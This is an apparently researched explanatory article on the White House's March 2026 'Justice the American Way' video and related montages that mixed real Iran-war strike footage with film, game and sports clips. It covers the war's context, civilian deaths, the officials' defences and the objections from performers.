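# The White House's "Justice the American Way" video and the Iran war meme exchange of 2026

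## The first week of the war and the White House's online style

The Justice video is a 42-second clip that the White House posted on X on the night of 5 March 2026, six days into the US-Israeli war on Iran, with the caption "JUSTICE THE AMERICAN WAY". It combines real footage of American strikes with scenes from films, television, video games and anime. It drew attention because the US government was presenting its own strikes as entertainment in a week when Iranians had just buried schoolchildren and the bodies of the first Americans killed had not yet been brought home.

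Stoddart (2026), in *White House posts so-called 'hype' videos combining real Iran war footage*, a report for ABC News, dates the post to Thursday night, 5 March. The Times of Israel's *White House posts montage of movie clips and real strikes on Iran* dates it to Friday, probably because late Thursday evening in Washington is already Friday morning in Jerusalem.

### From 28 February to 6 March

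President Donald Trump ordered the attack on Friday 27 February. Early on Saturday, Washington time, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, announced that air strikes had begun. Washington called its campaign Operation Epic Fury. An Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, at his compound, and the opening attacks killed several other senior officials. Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired missiles and drones at American bases and at Israel the same day.

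*Timeline* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the events that followed. Iran confirmed Khamenei's death on Sunday 1 March and declared national mourning. On Monday Iranian media reported that Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers carry much of the Gulf's oil. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with Iran, began firing on Israel the same day. On Tuesday the Israeli army announced a ground incursion into southern Lebanon. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March.

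In a recorded message on Sunday 1 March, Trump said of the American dead that "sadly, there will likely be more before it ends", and promised to avenge them. Some of the first to die were service members in Kuwait. On Wednesday 4 March the White House posted its first video mixing strike footage with entertainment, and the Justice video followed a day later. By Friday 6 March six Americans had died, and Stoddart noted that Trump was due the next day at their dignified transfer, the ceremony at which the military receives the bodies of its dead on American soil.

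The official reasons for the war changed. In his State of the Union address in February, Trump said that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could reach the United States. This was hard to reconcile with his earlier statements that American bombing in June 2025 had "obliterated" the programme, and with US intelligence reports that Iran would need until 2035 to build such missiles. The administration also cited regime change, Iran's killing of thousands of anti-government protesters that winter, and the country's oil and gas. In the first days of the campaign, CENTCOM said its instructions were to "dismantle the Iranian regime's security apparatus".

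By 6 March the White House had narrowed its stated aims to destroying Iran's missile arsenal and navy and ensuring that it never got a nuclear weapon. The aims Stoddart quotes do not include regime change. They appeared in the caption to another White House video, which combined footage of a real strike with a scene from the game *Grand Theft Auto*. Later in the year the goals shifted again, towards nuclear negotiations and reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed only after the war began.

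### The school in Minab

The deadliest strike on civilians came in the war's first hours, when a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the southern province of Hormozgan, at about 10:45 a.m. local time on 28 February. Families held the funeral on 3 March. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that on 4 March the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran condemned both the American and Israeli attacks and Iran's retaliation as contrary to the UN Charter. The White House posted the Justice video on 5 March.

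Counts of the dead at the school have fallen slightly since March, when the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a lawyers' human rights organisation, told the UN Human Rights Council that the attack had killed at least 175 people, "mainly girls". Iranian state media have put the figure at 168, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex and residential area in the city of Lamerd, which leaves about 156 for the school. A later breakdown of the victims lists 120 pupils, 73 boys and 47 girls, so "mainly girls" seems to have been wrong. Three more children are presumed dead, though searchers never found their remains. The best available figure is about 156 dead, some 120 of them children, but Associated Press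 cautions that there has been no final accounting.

The United States has come close to admitting the school strike but has not done so. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and that Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made". An Associated Press investigation had meanwhile concluded that at least one American missile hit the school. On 17 September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out both the school and Lamerd strikes, and that both were war crimes because the attacks were indiscriminate. In the school strike, it faulted the United States for not doing everything feasible to check whether the target was military.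 "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require, and the United States did not reply to the mission's requests for information and meetings. CENTCOM denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. When the mission reported, the Pentagon had still not published the findings of its own inquiry.

People involved in that inquiry have said that the military knew within hours that the strike on the school was American. The staff who run the White House's accounts may not have known this on 5 March, but they posted the video after the funeral and after a UN panel had publicly condemned the war, so the school had already drawn public attention.

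The same mission accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity, including murder, torture and imprisonment. Lotz reports that it counted at least 58 executions announced in Iran since the start of 2026, and that half of those executed were men the authorities had linked to the winter's protests.

### The toll and the war since March

Frank (2026), in *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*, reported that the Pentagon had counted 23 American service members dead and 865 wounded as of the end of October. Enemy fire killed 11 of the 23. The Pentagon classes the other 12 deaths as non-hostile, including six from the crash of a refuelling tanker in Iraq in March. The figure for Operation Epic Fury alone is only 15 deaths, because the Pentagon files casualties since 7 July under a second heading, "Overseas Operations". The Jerusalem Post's *US updates count of service members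 killed in Operation Epic Fury* relays a September *Washington Post* report that an earlier official count of 18 may have left out at least four people. Some independent estimates now stand at 26.

Estimates of the Iranian dead range from about 3,400 (the UN's humanitarian office) to 7,650 (Hengaw, a Kurdish rights group based in Norway). Most of the gap seems to come from differing counts of dead soldiers. Human Rights Activists in Iran, a group based in the United States, had documented 3,636 deaths by 7 April. It identified 1,701 as civilians, at least 254 of them children, and 1,221 as military, and could not classify the rest. The group believes its count omits many soldiers because the government hides military losses. Hengaw put the military dead at more than 6,600 by 8 April. In Lebanon, where Israel and Hezbollah have fought alongside the main war, the health ministry counts more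 than 4,300 dead.

Iran and the United States agreed a two-week ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Pakistan failed within days, the United States began a naval blockade, and Trump then extended the ceasefire without an end date. In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding meant to end the war, and their delegations then negotiated in Switzerland. But *US conducts additional strikes against multiple Iranian targets* (Shalvey, 2026) reported that American aircraft were hitting Iranian targets again before the end of the month. In July, after Iran attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, Trump declared the ceasefire "over". By the end of November, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled and the two sides were still trading strikes, though much less intensely than in the spring. The American blockade continues. On 4 December, CBS News' *Live Updates*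 (Andrews and Shawkat, 2026) quoted Iran's top security official as saying that there would be "no exceptions" to the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait. The White House's March videos date from the opening weeks of the war, which has now lasted nine months.

### How the administration was already posting

The style predated the war. In September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement, posted footage of its agents' operations set to the theme song of *Pokémon*, a children's cartoon about catching creatures. The caption was the franchise's slogan, "Gotta Catch 'Em All".

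That post is a meme. Memes are pictures, clips or phrases that people copy, alter and share online, relying on others to recognise them. Anyone who knew the song would compare detaining migrants to a children's collecting game without the department having to spell it out, and would either laugh or be appalled. Someone who had never heard of *Pokémon* would see only some arrests set to cheerful music.

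Trump went further on his own account. In October 2025, when large crowds across the United States marched against him under the slogan "No Kings", he posted an AI-generated video of himself in a crown, flying a fighter jet marked "King Trump" and dumping excrement on the protesters. In February 2026, the month before the Justice video, a racist clip showing Barack and Michelle Obama as monkeys appeared on his account. According to The Times of Israel, the White House first dismissed the objections as "fake outrage", then blamed a staff member and took the clip down.

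The earlier post of Trump's jet showed an invented scene that no viewer could have mistaken for a real event. The Homeland Security video showed real people in custody, with borrowed entertainment added to the footage. The Justice video is much closer to the Homeland Security video, even if it shares some of the jet post's tone.

Officials thought they had a practical reason to like the format. Stoddart describes "hype videos" on X and TikTok as a strategy the White House and the Pentagon had used across much of the president's agenda. In August 2025 Trump credited TikTok with winning him the young vote by 36 points. Exit polls from 2024 showed him losing voters under 30, but his belief may matter more than its accuracy in explaining why his staff kept making these videos.

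CENTCOM mostly publishes its footage plain. In early December, it announced that it had destroyed an Iranian sea drone in the Strait of Hormuz. The command released video of the strike and said when it happened, which stretch of coast the drone had come from and that the drone was trying to lay mines. A viewer may not believe these claims, but somebody could check them. The strikes in the Justice video also come from footage that the military had released, so the public has seen much the same raw material in two very different forms. The division is not simply between soldiers and politicians, since Stoddart includes Pentagon accounts among those that post hype videos.

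Plain footage can also be propaganda, which is communication meant to steer beliefs, feelings or attention towards a political end. Propaganda need not be false, and the AI-generated kind is now sometimes called slopaganda. A genuine clip of a missile hitting a launcher steers attention if the same command releases no clip of the missile that hit a school. In Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end*, Susan Carruthers, a historian at the University of Warwick, says television coverage of the 1991 Gulf War created the illusion of a "bloodless clinical endeavor". She now sees a "gleefulness" about the taking of life, which would mean that the newer footage invites people to enjoy what bombs do.

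Gamification of war is a narrower term that means presenting real combat with the images, scores and rewards of a video game. Stamping a game's kill message over a real truck as it blows up is gamification, because in the game that message means somebody has just died. Putting a film hero's line before an explosion makes a meme, and quite possibly propaganda, but it doesn't treat the strike as a move in a game. The White House used both devices within a day of each other. Axios lists *Call of Duty*, a series of shooting games, and *Wii Sports*, a family bowling and tennis game, among the material the administration has mixed into its war videos.

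## What the Justice video and its companions show

The 42-second Justice video combines footage of the strikes with clips from at least sixteen films, television series, games and anime. The average clip therefore lasts well under three seconds, enough for a famous face or a single line of dialogue. The video is set to a remix of "Techno Syndrome", the theme of the fighting-game series *Mortal Kombat*, according to Zotomayor's *Yu-Gi-Oh! official X account denies involvement with White House*.

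### From "Wake up" to "Flawless victory"

The video opens with a clip from *Iron Man 2* in which Tony Stark, an arms maker turned superhero played by Robert Downey Jr., claps his hands to switch on his computers and says "Wake up, daddy's home." The Times of Israel speculated that the line might be a nod to Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, who once called Trump "daddy". Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, used the line as his caption when he reposted the video, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump team under fire for gamifying war* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*.

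Ynet's *Meme warfare* has the fullest account of what comes next. Russell Crowe appears as the enslaved Roman general of *Gladiator*, and Mel Gibson as William Wallace, the medieval Scottish rebel of *Braveheart*. Tom Cruise flies a fighter in *Top Gun: Maverick*. Then Bob Odenkirk, as the crooked lawyer Saul Goodman in *Better Call Saul*, shouts "You can't conceive of what I'm capable of." Keanu Reeves, as the retired assassin John Wick, says he thinks he is back. Bryan Cranston, as the chemistry teacher turned drug maker Walter White in *Breaking Bad*, says "I am the danger", a boast he makes to his frightened wife in the series.

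Footage of real strikes repeatedly interrupts the Hollywood clips. In *The Trump White House’s Vision of War as Nihilist Entertainment*, written for The Nation, Schwartz (2026) describes Christopher Reeve's Superman saying he fights for "truth, justice, and the American way" just before a shot of a real target blowing up. The White House took its caption from this motto but left out "truth". Cosmic Book News' *White House Video Uses Superman, Iron Man, Deadpool And More Hollywood Clips* credits Reeve's 1978 film and an earlier television series with making the motto famous.

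Several other clips are harder to place in the running order. Cruise appears again in *Tropic Thunder*, a comedy about actors making a war film. International Business Times UK's *Why Ben Stiller Wants Tropic Thunder Off Trump's White House Screening List* (2026) identifies the shot as his character Les Grossman, a bombastic producer, dancing. Mouriquand (2026), in Euronews's *‘Slopaganda’*, also spotted Deadpool, a wisecracking and very violent superhero, and Kylo Ren, a villain from the later *Star Wars* films. Master Chief, the armoured soldier of the *Halo* games, says he is "finishing this fight", according to Military Times (2026). The Department of Homeland Security had already used those words in an October 2025 post recruiting immigration agents, which Thubron (2026) reproduces in *The White House used Call of Duty "nuke" killstreak footage*.

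Towards the end, a clip from a real briefing shows Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, saying "F-A". The video then cuts to a *Transformers* film, in which a giant robot says "time to find out". Together they make "fuck around and find out", a phrase popular in the administration that means roughly "provoke us and see what happens", though nobody says the swear word aloud. The joke implies that Iran brought the strikes on itself, a claim that was disputed in the first week of March, but nobody on screen argues for it. Trump does not appear in the reel, and Schwartz points out that Hegseth is the only real person in it.

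The Independent's report, republished by Newswav, gives the most exact account of the video's last few seconds. An American weapon hits an Iranian ship, an animated character says "Now end this!", and the White House logo flashes up as a voice says "Flawless Victory". SoraNews24's *Yu-Gi-Oh rights holders address use of anime clip in White House post* (2026) identifies the character as Yugi, the hero of *Yu-Gi-Oh!*, a Japanese cartoon about a card game, speaking in the English voice of the actor Dan Green. Beerus, a god of destruction from the *Dragon Ball* series, also appears in close-up near the end. One *Yu-Gi-Oh!* fan, whom Zotomayor cites, pointed out that the original scene ends with Yugi exclaiming, "There is no true victory at the end of hatred," a line that comes after the point where the White House's version stops.

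In *Mortal Kombat*, the announcer says "flawless victory" when a player wins a round without taking damage. An Iranian drone had already killed six Americans at a port in Kuwait when the White House posted the video.

Only some of the characters in the clips are heroes, although The Times of Israel described the clips as showing male actors cast as heroes. Walter White and Saul Goodman are criminals, and Kylo Ren is a villain. Mouriquand noted that William Wallace spends *Braveheart* resisting an invading foreign army. The borrowed lines share menace more than virtue. White's "I am the danger" and Goodman's "You can't conceive of what I'm capable of" are spoken by men written as cautionary figures in their own series.

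### The companion videos by date

On 3 March, two days before the Justice video, the White House posted a 38-second clip on TikTok with the caption "OPERATION EPIC FURY". A remix of the dance song "Macarena" plays over shots of a B-1 bomber parked on a tarmac, a B-2 stealth bomber against clouds, what appears to be an F-35C fighter leaving an aircraft carrier, and several explosions. Reuters found that some of the aircraft shots were older stock footage not from this war, according to its report *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026), republished by Interaksyon.

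That finding concerns only aircraft, not explosions, and only one of about a dozen clips. A parked bomber looks much the same in any year, so an old shot of one misleads less than an old explosion would. Still, the caption named the current campaign, and an ordinary viewer could not tell which pictures belonged to it.

The *Call of Duty* video followed on 4 March, with the caption "Courtesy of the Red, White & Blue", the title of a Toby Keith song about war from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 65-second video opens with footage of someone playing *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 3*, released in 2023. The player sets off a killstreak, a reward for killing a certain number of opponents without dying. This one, named Mass Guided Bombs, requires thirty kills. Thubron explains that it starts a ten-second countdown, after which the bombs kill everyone and the match ends immediately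 with a win for the team that called them in. Insider Gaming recognised the setting as a map called Afghan.

The video then switches from the game's bombs to real ones. The Daily Beast describes the launch of a plane and two projectiles, followed by black-and-white footage of strikes with "+100" over them. In *Call of Duty*, a player earns that many points for eliminating an enemy. The New Republic's *Trump Posts Video Showing Iran War as a Wii Sports Game* describes a shot in which the "+100" appears as a weapon hits a truck. The music is "Bonfire", by the rapper Childish Gambino, and a deep voice says "We're winning this fight." The White House later took the video down.

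Two shorter videos went up on 5 March, before the Justice video. One shows strikes set to the words "Kaboom, kablow" from Miami XO's rap song "Bazooka". It is probably the post that The Daily Wire (2026) reproduces with the caption "No pause. No hesitation." The other lasts 14 seconds and alternates explosions with clips of the children's cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants asking "Wanna see me do it again?" The caption includes a promise that the United States "will not stop until the objectives are met" but does not specify the objectives.

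The *Grand Theft Auto* video came out on Friday 6 March. Carl "CJ" Johnson, the gang member whom players control in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, walks through his neighbourhood and says "Ah shit, here we go again." A strike then destroys what appears to be a box truck, and the word "wasted" appears in red. As The Independent and The Express Tribune correctly explain, players see this word when their own character dies, so by the game's rules the viewer has just lost. Stoddart mistook it for the game's message for a kill. The editors presumably intended only the slang meaning, that the truck had been destroyed.

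Two sports montages followed the same day. "Pure American dominance" alternates Major League Baseball players at bat with explosions. "Touchdown" does the same with American football tackles, set to AC/DC's "Thunderstruck", and cuts away as the players collide. Tackles are meant to prevent touchdowns, so here too the editors seem to have chosen clips for impact without worrying about whether they made sense. Military Times counted six such posts that Friday, but its count includes the Justice video, posted late on Thursday Washington time, and apparently the SpongeBob video too.

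By 9 March the White House had also used a clip of a green lizard from the end credits of Pixar's 2025 film *Elio*. The lizard repeatedly taps a screen while a voice says the word "lizard" over and over. People had been using the clip since that year to joke about doing the same thing repeatedly. In the White House's version, images of missile launches follow every tap.

The White House posted a 34-second bowling video captioned "STRIKE" on the evening of Wednesday 11 March, as Politis' *White House Video Shows Iran as Bowling Pins in War Messaging* records. The Daily Beast's *White House Posts Utterly Deranged Bowling Video to Hype Trump’s War* describes it shot by shot. It opens with Pete Weber, a professional bowler, about to win the 2012 US Open, then switches to animated bowling pins scowling in a desert. Several pull out guns, and one holds a sign that reads "We won't stop making nuclear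 weapons." Back in the alley, the pins stand under another sign, "Iranian regime officials". A ball painted like the American flag sends them flying while Lynyrd Skynyrd's "Free Bird" plays, a jet crosses the sky, and real bombing footage follows. This seems to be the only video in the series in which Iranians appear as characters.

The 52-second *Wii Sports* video, captioned "UNDEFEATED", came a day later. Schwartz called it the second pop-culture clip of the war, although about ten had come before it. It looks like the start of Nintendo's 2006 family game. "Operation Epic Fury" appears in the game's pale blue lettering, a cursor clicks "start", and small cartoon people bowl, play golf and baseball, and shoot arrows at targets to gentle keyboard music. Whenever one scores, the video cuts to a real explosion at night, partly covered by a bright caption such as "Hole in one!" or "Out of the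 park!"

### Cuts, scores and missing people

Most of these videos use the same kind of cut. A film hero makes a threat or a batter swings, and a real explosion replaces what came next in the original. Film audiences are used to seeing consecutive shots as cause and effect, so they follow the sequence at once, even when the shots are as unrelated as Christopher Reeve and a missile launcher in Iran. The SpongeBob video differs slightly because it begins with a strike. SpongeBob then offers to do it again and a second explosion follows, so the only reason shown for the second strike is that the first was fun to watch.

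The cut also removes information. In its own posts, CENTCOM often states what a weapon hit and when, but the montages replace those details with a line of dialogue. The *Grand Theft Auto* post is a partial exception because its caption listed three war aims, but viewers still can't tell from it whose truck was destroyed or how destroying it served any of those aims.

The scores also present the strike as a success. Footage from a weapon's camera shows an explosion, but someone has to establish afterwards whether the crew hit the right target. "+100" and "Hole in one!" treat that question as already settled. The golf and baseball captions in particular reward good aim, but a missile can land exactly where its crew aimed it and still hit the wrong building. A score for accuracy can't reflect that kind of failure, which the UN mission found at Minab.

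Roger Stahl, a scholar of war and media, says in the PBS report *White House turns to internet memes to promote Iran war* (Landers, 2026) that people are almost entirely missing from the strike footage. Schwartz saw only military structures and tanks in the *Wii Sports* video. An Associated Press report in The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, lists buildings, planes and vehicles in the SpongeBob video. Part of the reason is that CENTCOM's raw footage comes mostly from thermal cameras on drones and gunships, according to The Express Tribune, and from that height a human body is a small pale smudge, if it is visible at all.

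The reports describe no victim whom a viewer could recognise as a particular person, but at least one video may show people being hit. The Express Tribune describes the strikes in the *Grand Theft Auto* video as "showing trucks and people engulfed in flames", while Stoddart mentions only the truck. The Express Tribune was summarising The Washington Post, whose reporters may have looked more closely at the few grainy frames. The moving truck had a driver even if he isn't visible, and the ship at the end of the Justice video presumably had a crew.

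Selection plays a part too, since the White House could pick the most striking explosions from whatever the military had chosen to release.

All of this matters more because the videos don't mark which pictures are real. Stoddart noted that the *Call of Duty* video has no such marking. Riley MacLeod, an editor at a website about video games who could be expected to tell the difference, wrote in Aftermath's *Call Of Duty Enters The White House’s Arsenal Of Memes* (2026) of being unsure whether the exploding vehicles came from Iran or from the game until the original footage turned up online. The game's realism also contributes to the confusion. MacLeod quotes a developer saying in 2019 that the series aimed to depict "what the modern battlefield looks like".

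Thubron collects older cases of confusion between games and war, most of which involve somebody passing off a game as real. In 2017 Russia's defence ministry presented a picture from a mobile phone game as "irrefutable evidence" that the United States was helping the Islamic State group. A Pakistani politician once praised the skill of a pilot who existed only in *Grand Theft Auto V*. The White House never claimed that its game footage was real. Its *Call of Duty* video carries the opposite risk, that viewers will take real deaths for part of the game. That risk is much smaller in the Justice video, because viewers are unlikely to mistake film clips such as Russell Crowe in Roman armour for recordings of the Iran war, and the grey strike footage stands out against them.

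It is fairly clear that the strike footage came from CENTCOM. The Daily Wire and The Express Tribune both trace it there, and Atlanta Black Star says some of it appears to come directly from CENTCOM's posts on X. The date and location of each strike are much less clear. The Associated Press said only that the imagery in the series was "presumably" of the Iran war, and a picture caption in The Times of Israel calls one frame "undated and unlocated". Atlanta Black Star says the Justice video shows strikes on Tehran, but at least one must have been elsewhere, because its target is a ship and Tehran is hundreds of kilometres from the open sea.

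### Whether the White House used generative AI

Many of the pro-Iranian videos that circulated in the same weeks were made with generative AI, software that produces new pictures, sound or video on request, and some outlets have described the White House's videos the same way. *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that the White House "according to reports" posted AI-generated videos, but it does not name the reports or identify a generated shot. For the Justice video itself, it relies on ABC News, which described existing clips with strikes between them. 404 Media places the *Call of Duty* and *Grand Theft Auto* posts in an AI "slopaganda proxy war", but the phrase covers the whole contest between the two governments, and the same passage dismisses these posts as the sort of meme already out of fashion on Reddit ten years ago.

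The word "slopaganda" has probably added to the confusion. Mouriquand reports that people online were calling the Justice video slopaganda, and explains the term as "slop" plus "propaganda", without mentioning AI. A reader who knew the term from the researchers who coined it for AI-generated material would naturally conclude that the video was made with AI.

The detailed descriptions suggest that the videos were made from existing clips rather than generated by AI. Fortune (2026), in an article about Iran's AI videos, describes the White House's memes as using clips from American television shows and sports. Reporters and fans have identified the source of every borrowed clip they describe in the Justice video, often including the character, and the footage of strikes came from the military. Nothing on screen would have required an AI generator, and the same is true of the SpongeBob, *Grand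 Theft Auto*, *Call of Duty*, *Wii Sports*, lizard and sports videos. Somebody may have used AI to find clips or clean up the sound, but viewers could not tell. In the Reuters report, Craig Silverman, a researcher on digital deception, says that a White House staff member could now make something presentable in half an hour with "one of these tools", but he does not identify what the staff used.

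The New Republic calls the armed pins in the bowling video "AI-generated", and AlterNet's *Stunning new White House video shocks critics* calls the whole thing a "new AI video". The Daily Beast, which describes the animation in the most detail, calls it only animation. AlterNet's account is imprecise elsewhere. It says the pins represent the people of Iran and the ball represents Trump, but the video shows a sign about regime officials and a ball with a flag on it. The New Republic is more careful but gives no evidence that the pins were AI-generated.

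The bowling pins were probably AI-generated, though the evidence is circumstantial. The pins and their sign about nuclear weapons do not look borrowed, so somebody must have made them for the video, and quickly, because the war was less than two weeks old. The White House had also previously posted an AI-generated picture of Trump dressed as Master Chief. However, bowling alleys have shown crude cartoons of angry pins on their overhead screens for decades, and an animator could have imitated that style without AI. The pins take up only part of the 34-second video, which also includes a 2012 television broadcast and footage of real bombing.

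### Intent and effect

The footage shows which clips the editors put together, but their reasons have to come from other evidence. Mouriquand may be right that the choice of characters like Walter White was a sign that the White House lacked self-awareness and "cultural literacy", but a staff member who knew *Breaking Bad* well could have picked the same two seconds as one who had never finished it. People who make memes often quote villains knowingly and enjoy the complaints of anyone who points it out.

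Schwartz writes that the *Wii Sports* video "seems to be inspired" by recruitment films that the Islamic State group made about a decade ago, with graphics in the style of *Call of Duty* and *Grand Theft Auto*. The videos do resemble each other, but both sets of editors may have borrowed independently from popular games to reach young men. In the same article, Schwartz says it is unclear whether the clips aim to win over the war's critics on the right or merely to annoy them, and that the White House may not know either.

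The Associated Press found it "hard not to see the thinking here", namely that the more cinematic the content, the more people might support the war. This is a reasonable guess about motive, but it conflates what the staff believed with whether they were right, and each needs its own evidence. They may have believed that explosions and film stars would build support, and they may have been wrong. One viewer could come away from the *Wii Sports* video impressed by American aim, while another could feel sick at seeing "Hole in one!" over a burning building. Finding out how many people had either reaction would require a survey of viewers.

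## What the White House said, and its use of other people's work

The White House first defended its war videos on Friday 6 March, the day after it posted the Justice video. Anna Kelly, a spokeswoman, told Stoddart that the "legacy media" wanted an apology for "highlighting the United States Military's incredible success". She promised that the White House would keep showing the destruction of Iran's missiles, factories and "dreams of owning a nuclear weapon". The statement was evidently prepared, since the Washington Examiner, the Associated Press, PBS and others published the same sentences over the next two weeks. Kelly gave a reason for publishing strike footage, which CENTCOM was already doing, but did not explain the use of SpongeBob with it.

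In Axios' *The gamification of war* (2026), Kelly adds that "no one is mocking our soldiers". This responds to the complaint that the videos insulted the American dead, but not to the complaint that they made light of Iranian deaths.

Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, instead said the videos had drawn "more than 2 billion impressions" in a few days, according to NBC News Clone's *The White House compares deadly conflict to video games and movies* (2026), a reworked copy of an NBC News report. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so the figure does not count people. Leavitt also said that people were talking about the success of the war, and "that's exactly the point".

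Steven Cheung, the communications director, mostly joked. He posted the *Grand Theft Auto* video with the button sequence that gives a player unlimited ammunition, thanked CNN for showing "all of our banger videos", and greeted critics with "W's in the chat, boys!", which is how viewers of a livestream cheer a win. On 13 March he thanked the news channel MS NOW for showing that the videos were having "a positive effect on polling and messaging". Cheung was presenting a question from the host as a finding. According to Mediaite's *Trump White House Thanks MS NOW for Amplifying Its Iran War Videos*, the host mentioned a poll in which opposition to the strikes had softened and asked a guest, the former Bush adviser Mark McKinnon, whether the messaging was taking hold. McKinnon warned that such videos desensitise people, then said that perhaps some of the messaging was taking hold.

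Two more officials spoke to Politico anonymously. One claimed more than three billion impressions in four days, according to The Daily Beast. The other said, "We're over here just grinding away on banger memes, dude." Newswav also quotes the second official as saying "there's an entertainment factor to what we do".

### What the officials said the videos were for

The videos serve some of the officials' several stated aims better than others. Kelly's stated aim was to show military success, but plain footage would have been enough for that. The White House was also posting clips of Trump and Admiral Cooper talking about the war, as well as a "mission update" that counted the targets destroyed.

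Daily Herald's *In Trump’s war messaging, veterans see something new — and disturbing*, a reprint from The Washington Post, reports that the White House also described the memes as an expression of pride in the operation and in "the most lethal fighting force in the world". Olivia Wales, another spokeswoman, said in the same report that Trump "grieves for our fallen heroes". Pride might justify a stirring film about pilots, but it is harder to see how it would lead to a cartoon lizard tapping a screen.

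The White House told Landers that the videos were a modern way to communicate with younger audiences, which may explain the borrowed clips. The White House may also have wanted attention for its own sake. A former White House official told NBC that the staff who run the accounts have "a creative license to attract new eyeballs and make the political class uncomfortable".

Some observers thought the audience was narrower than "young people", and entirely domestic. Experts told Reuters, in a report republished by Interaksyon, that the campaign was aimed mainly at young men. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, noted that many of Trump's loudest fans are young white men who play games and follow sport. On this view, the White House was entertaining people who already liked the president and annoying people who already didn't, while making little attempt to persuade the undecided.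 The football video fits this argument well, since few people outside North America would recognise a Baltimore Ravens safety from a single tackle. The Justice video fits it less well, because *Iron Man*, *Halo* and *Dragon Ball* have fans all over the world. A caption such as "will not stop until the objectives are met" could also be a threat to Tehran. But no official named Iranians, allied governments or sceptical Americans as people the videos were meant to persuade.

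### Kesha and the value of a complaint

Cheung explained the attention strategy most fully in a reply to the singer Kesha on Monday 2 March, three days before the Justice video. The White House had set a TikTok video called "Lethality" to her song "Blow", and Kesha wrote that she did not approve of her music "being used to promote violence of any kind". TheWrap's *White House Roasts Kesha for Objecting to Her Song Being Used* quotes Cheung's answer that evening, "All these 'singers' keep falling for this." He added that complaints only bring the White House "more attention and more view counts", because people get curious about what has upset a singer.

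His deputy, Kaelan Dorr, compared her complaints to the spinach that gives the cartoon sailor Popeye his strength. "Memes? They'll continue," Dorr said in The Daily Beast's *Pop Star Tells White House ‘Perverts’ to Stop Using Her Song*. "Winning? Will also continue."

"Lethality", which the Washington Post called a war meme, shows a jet firing a missile into a ship. But the White House posted it on 10 February, 18 days before the war began, so the exchange is about a method the White House had already adopted, not about the Iran videos in particular.

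When Kesha objected to the video, she told her 2.8 million followers on X that it existed. Cheung had 137,000 followers and Dorr had 50,000. Some of her followers went to look for the video, and news outlets described it again when they wrote about the quarrel. A platform that promotes posts with many comments will also promote posts that draw angry comments.

It is unclear whether this happened with "Lethality". The video had about 1.9 million views when The Daily Beast wrote about it, but it had been online for three weeks by then. Without a count from just before Kesha's post, nobody can tell how many of those views she brought. She also got a result, as the TikTok post had lost its sound by 10 March, according to The 100 Percenters' *Kesha Calls Out White House for Using “Blow” in War Post* (2026).

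Taylor Swift's case is better evidence that Trump's staff provoke singers on purpose, because the captions they wrote invited a reply. His campaign's TikTok account used her song "August" with a caption that tagged her and predicted that she would be "super excited". Mediaite's *Taylor Swift Songs Removed from Trump Campaign and White House Social Media* reports that the song was soon replaced by a notice that the copyright owner had not made it available. Georgi's *Taylor Swift Removes Yet Another Song From Yet Another White House TikTok* reports that the White House account later used another of her songs with the caption "We know you think about us", and that this song was removed within hours.

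### The people in the clips

Ben Stiller, who directed and starred in *Tropic Thunder*, was among the first to object to the Justice video. By 7 March he had asked the White House to remove the clip, saying that "we never gave you permission" and that "war is not a movie". Steve Downes, the voice of Master Chief in the *Halo* games, objected on Sunday 8 March. He said that nobody had consulted him and that he did not endorse the video or its message, and he demanded that the makers of "this disgusting and juvenile war porn" remove his voice immediately. VGC's *Master Chief voice actor demands his voice be removed* has his full statement.

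Marty O'Donnell, the original composer of the *Halo* music and then a candidate for Congress, wrote that he "TOTALLY" approved of the use of his music, according to Blaze Media's *'Juvenile war porn'* (2026). He called Stiller a "sensitive artist".

The football video upset several of the men in it. NBC Sports' *NFL stays silent on use of copyrighted content* quotes Kenny Bell, a former college player, who said it "makes me sick" to have his play associated with "bombing human beings". Ryan Clark, a former Pittsburgh Steelers safety, called the post "disgusting and despicable". The Baltimore Banner reported that Ed Reed wrote "I do not approve this message" on X. According to Atlanta Tribune, a representative of Ray Lewis, Reed's former teammate, asked the White House to remove Lewis from the video.

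The National Football League did not answer reporters' questions, and Major League Baseball declined to comment on the baseball video. The NFL's silence was surprising because it normally controls the use of its footage strictly. NBC pays to show highlights on a daily football programme but must replace them with still pictures in the clips it posts online. In 2015, according to EssentiallySports, the sports sites Deadspin and SB Nation had their accounts suspended over game footage. More than 16,000 people signed a petition asking the league to treat the White House the same way. Bell said he doubted he was even allowed to use the clip of his own play, and he wanted the league to treat the White House "like they'd treat me".

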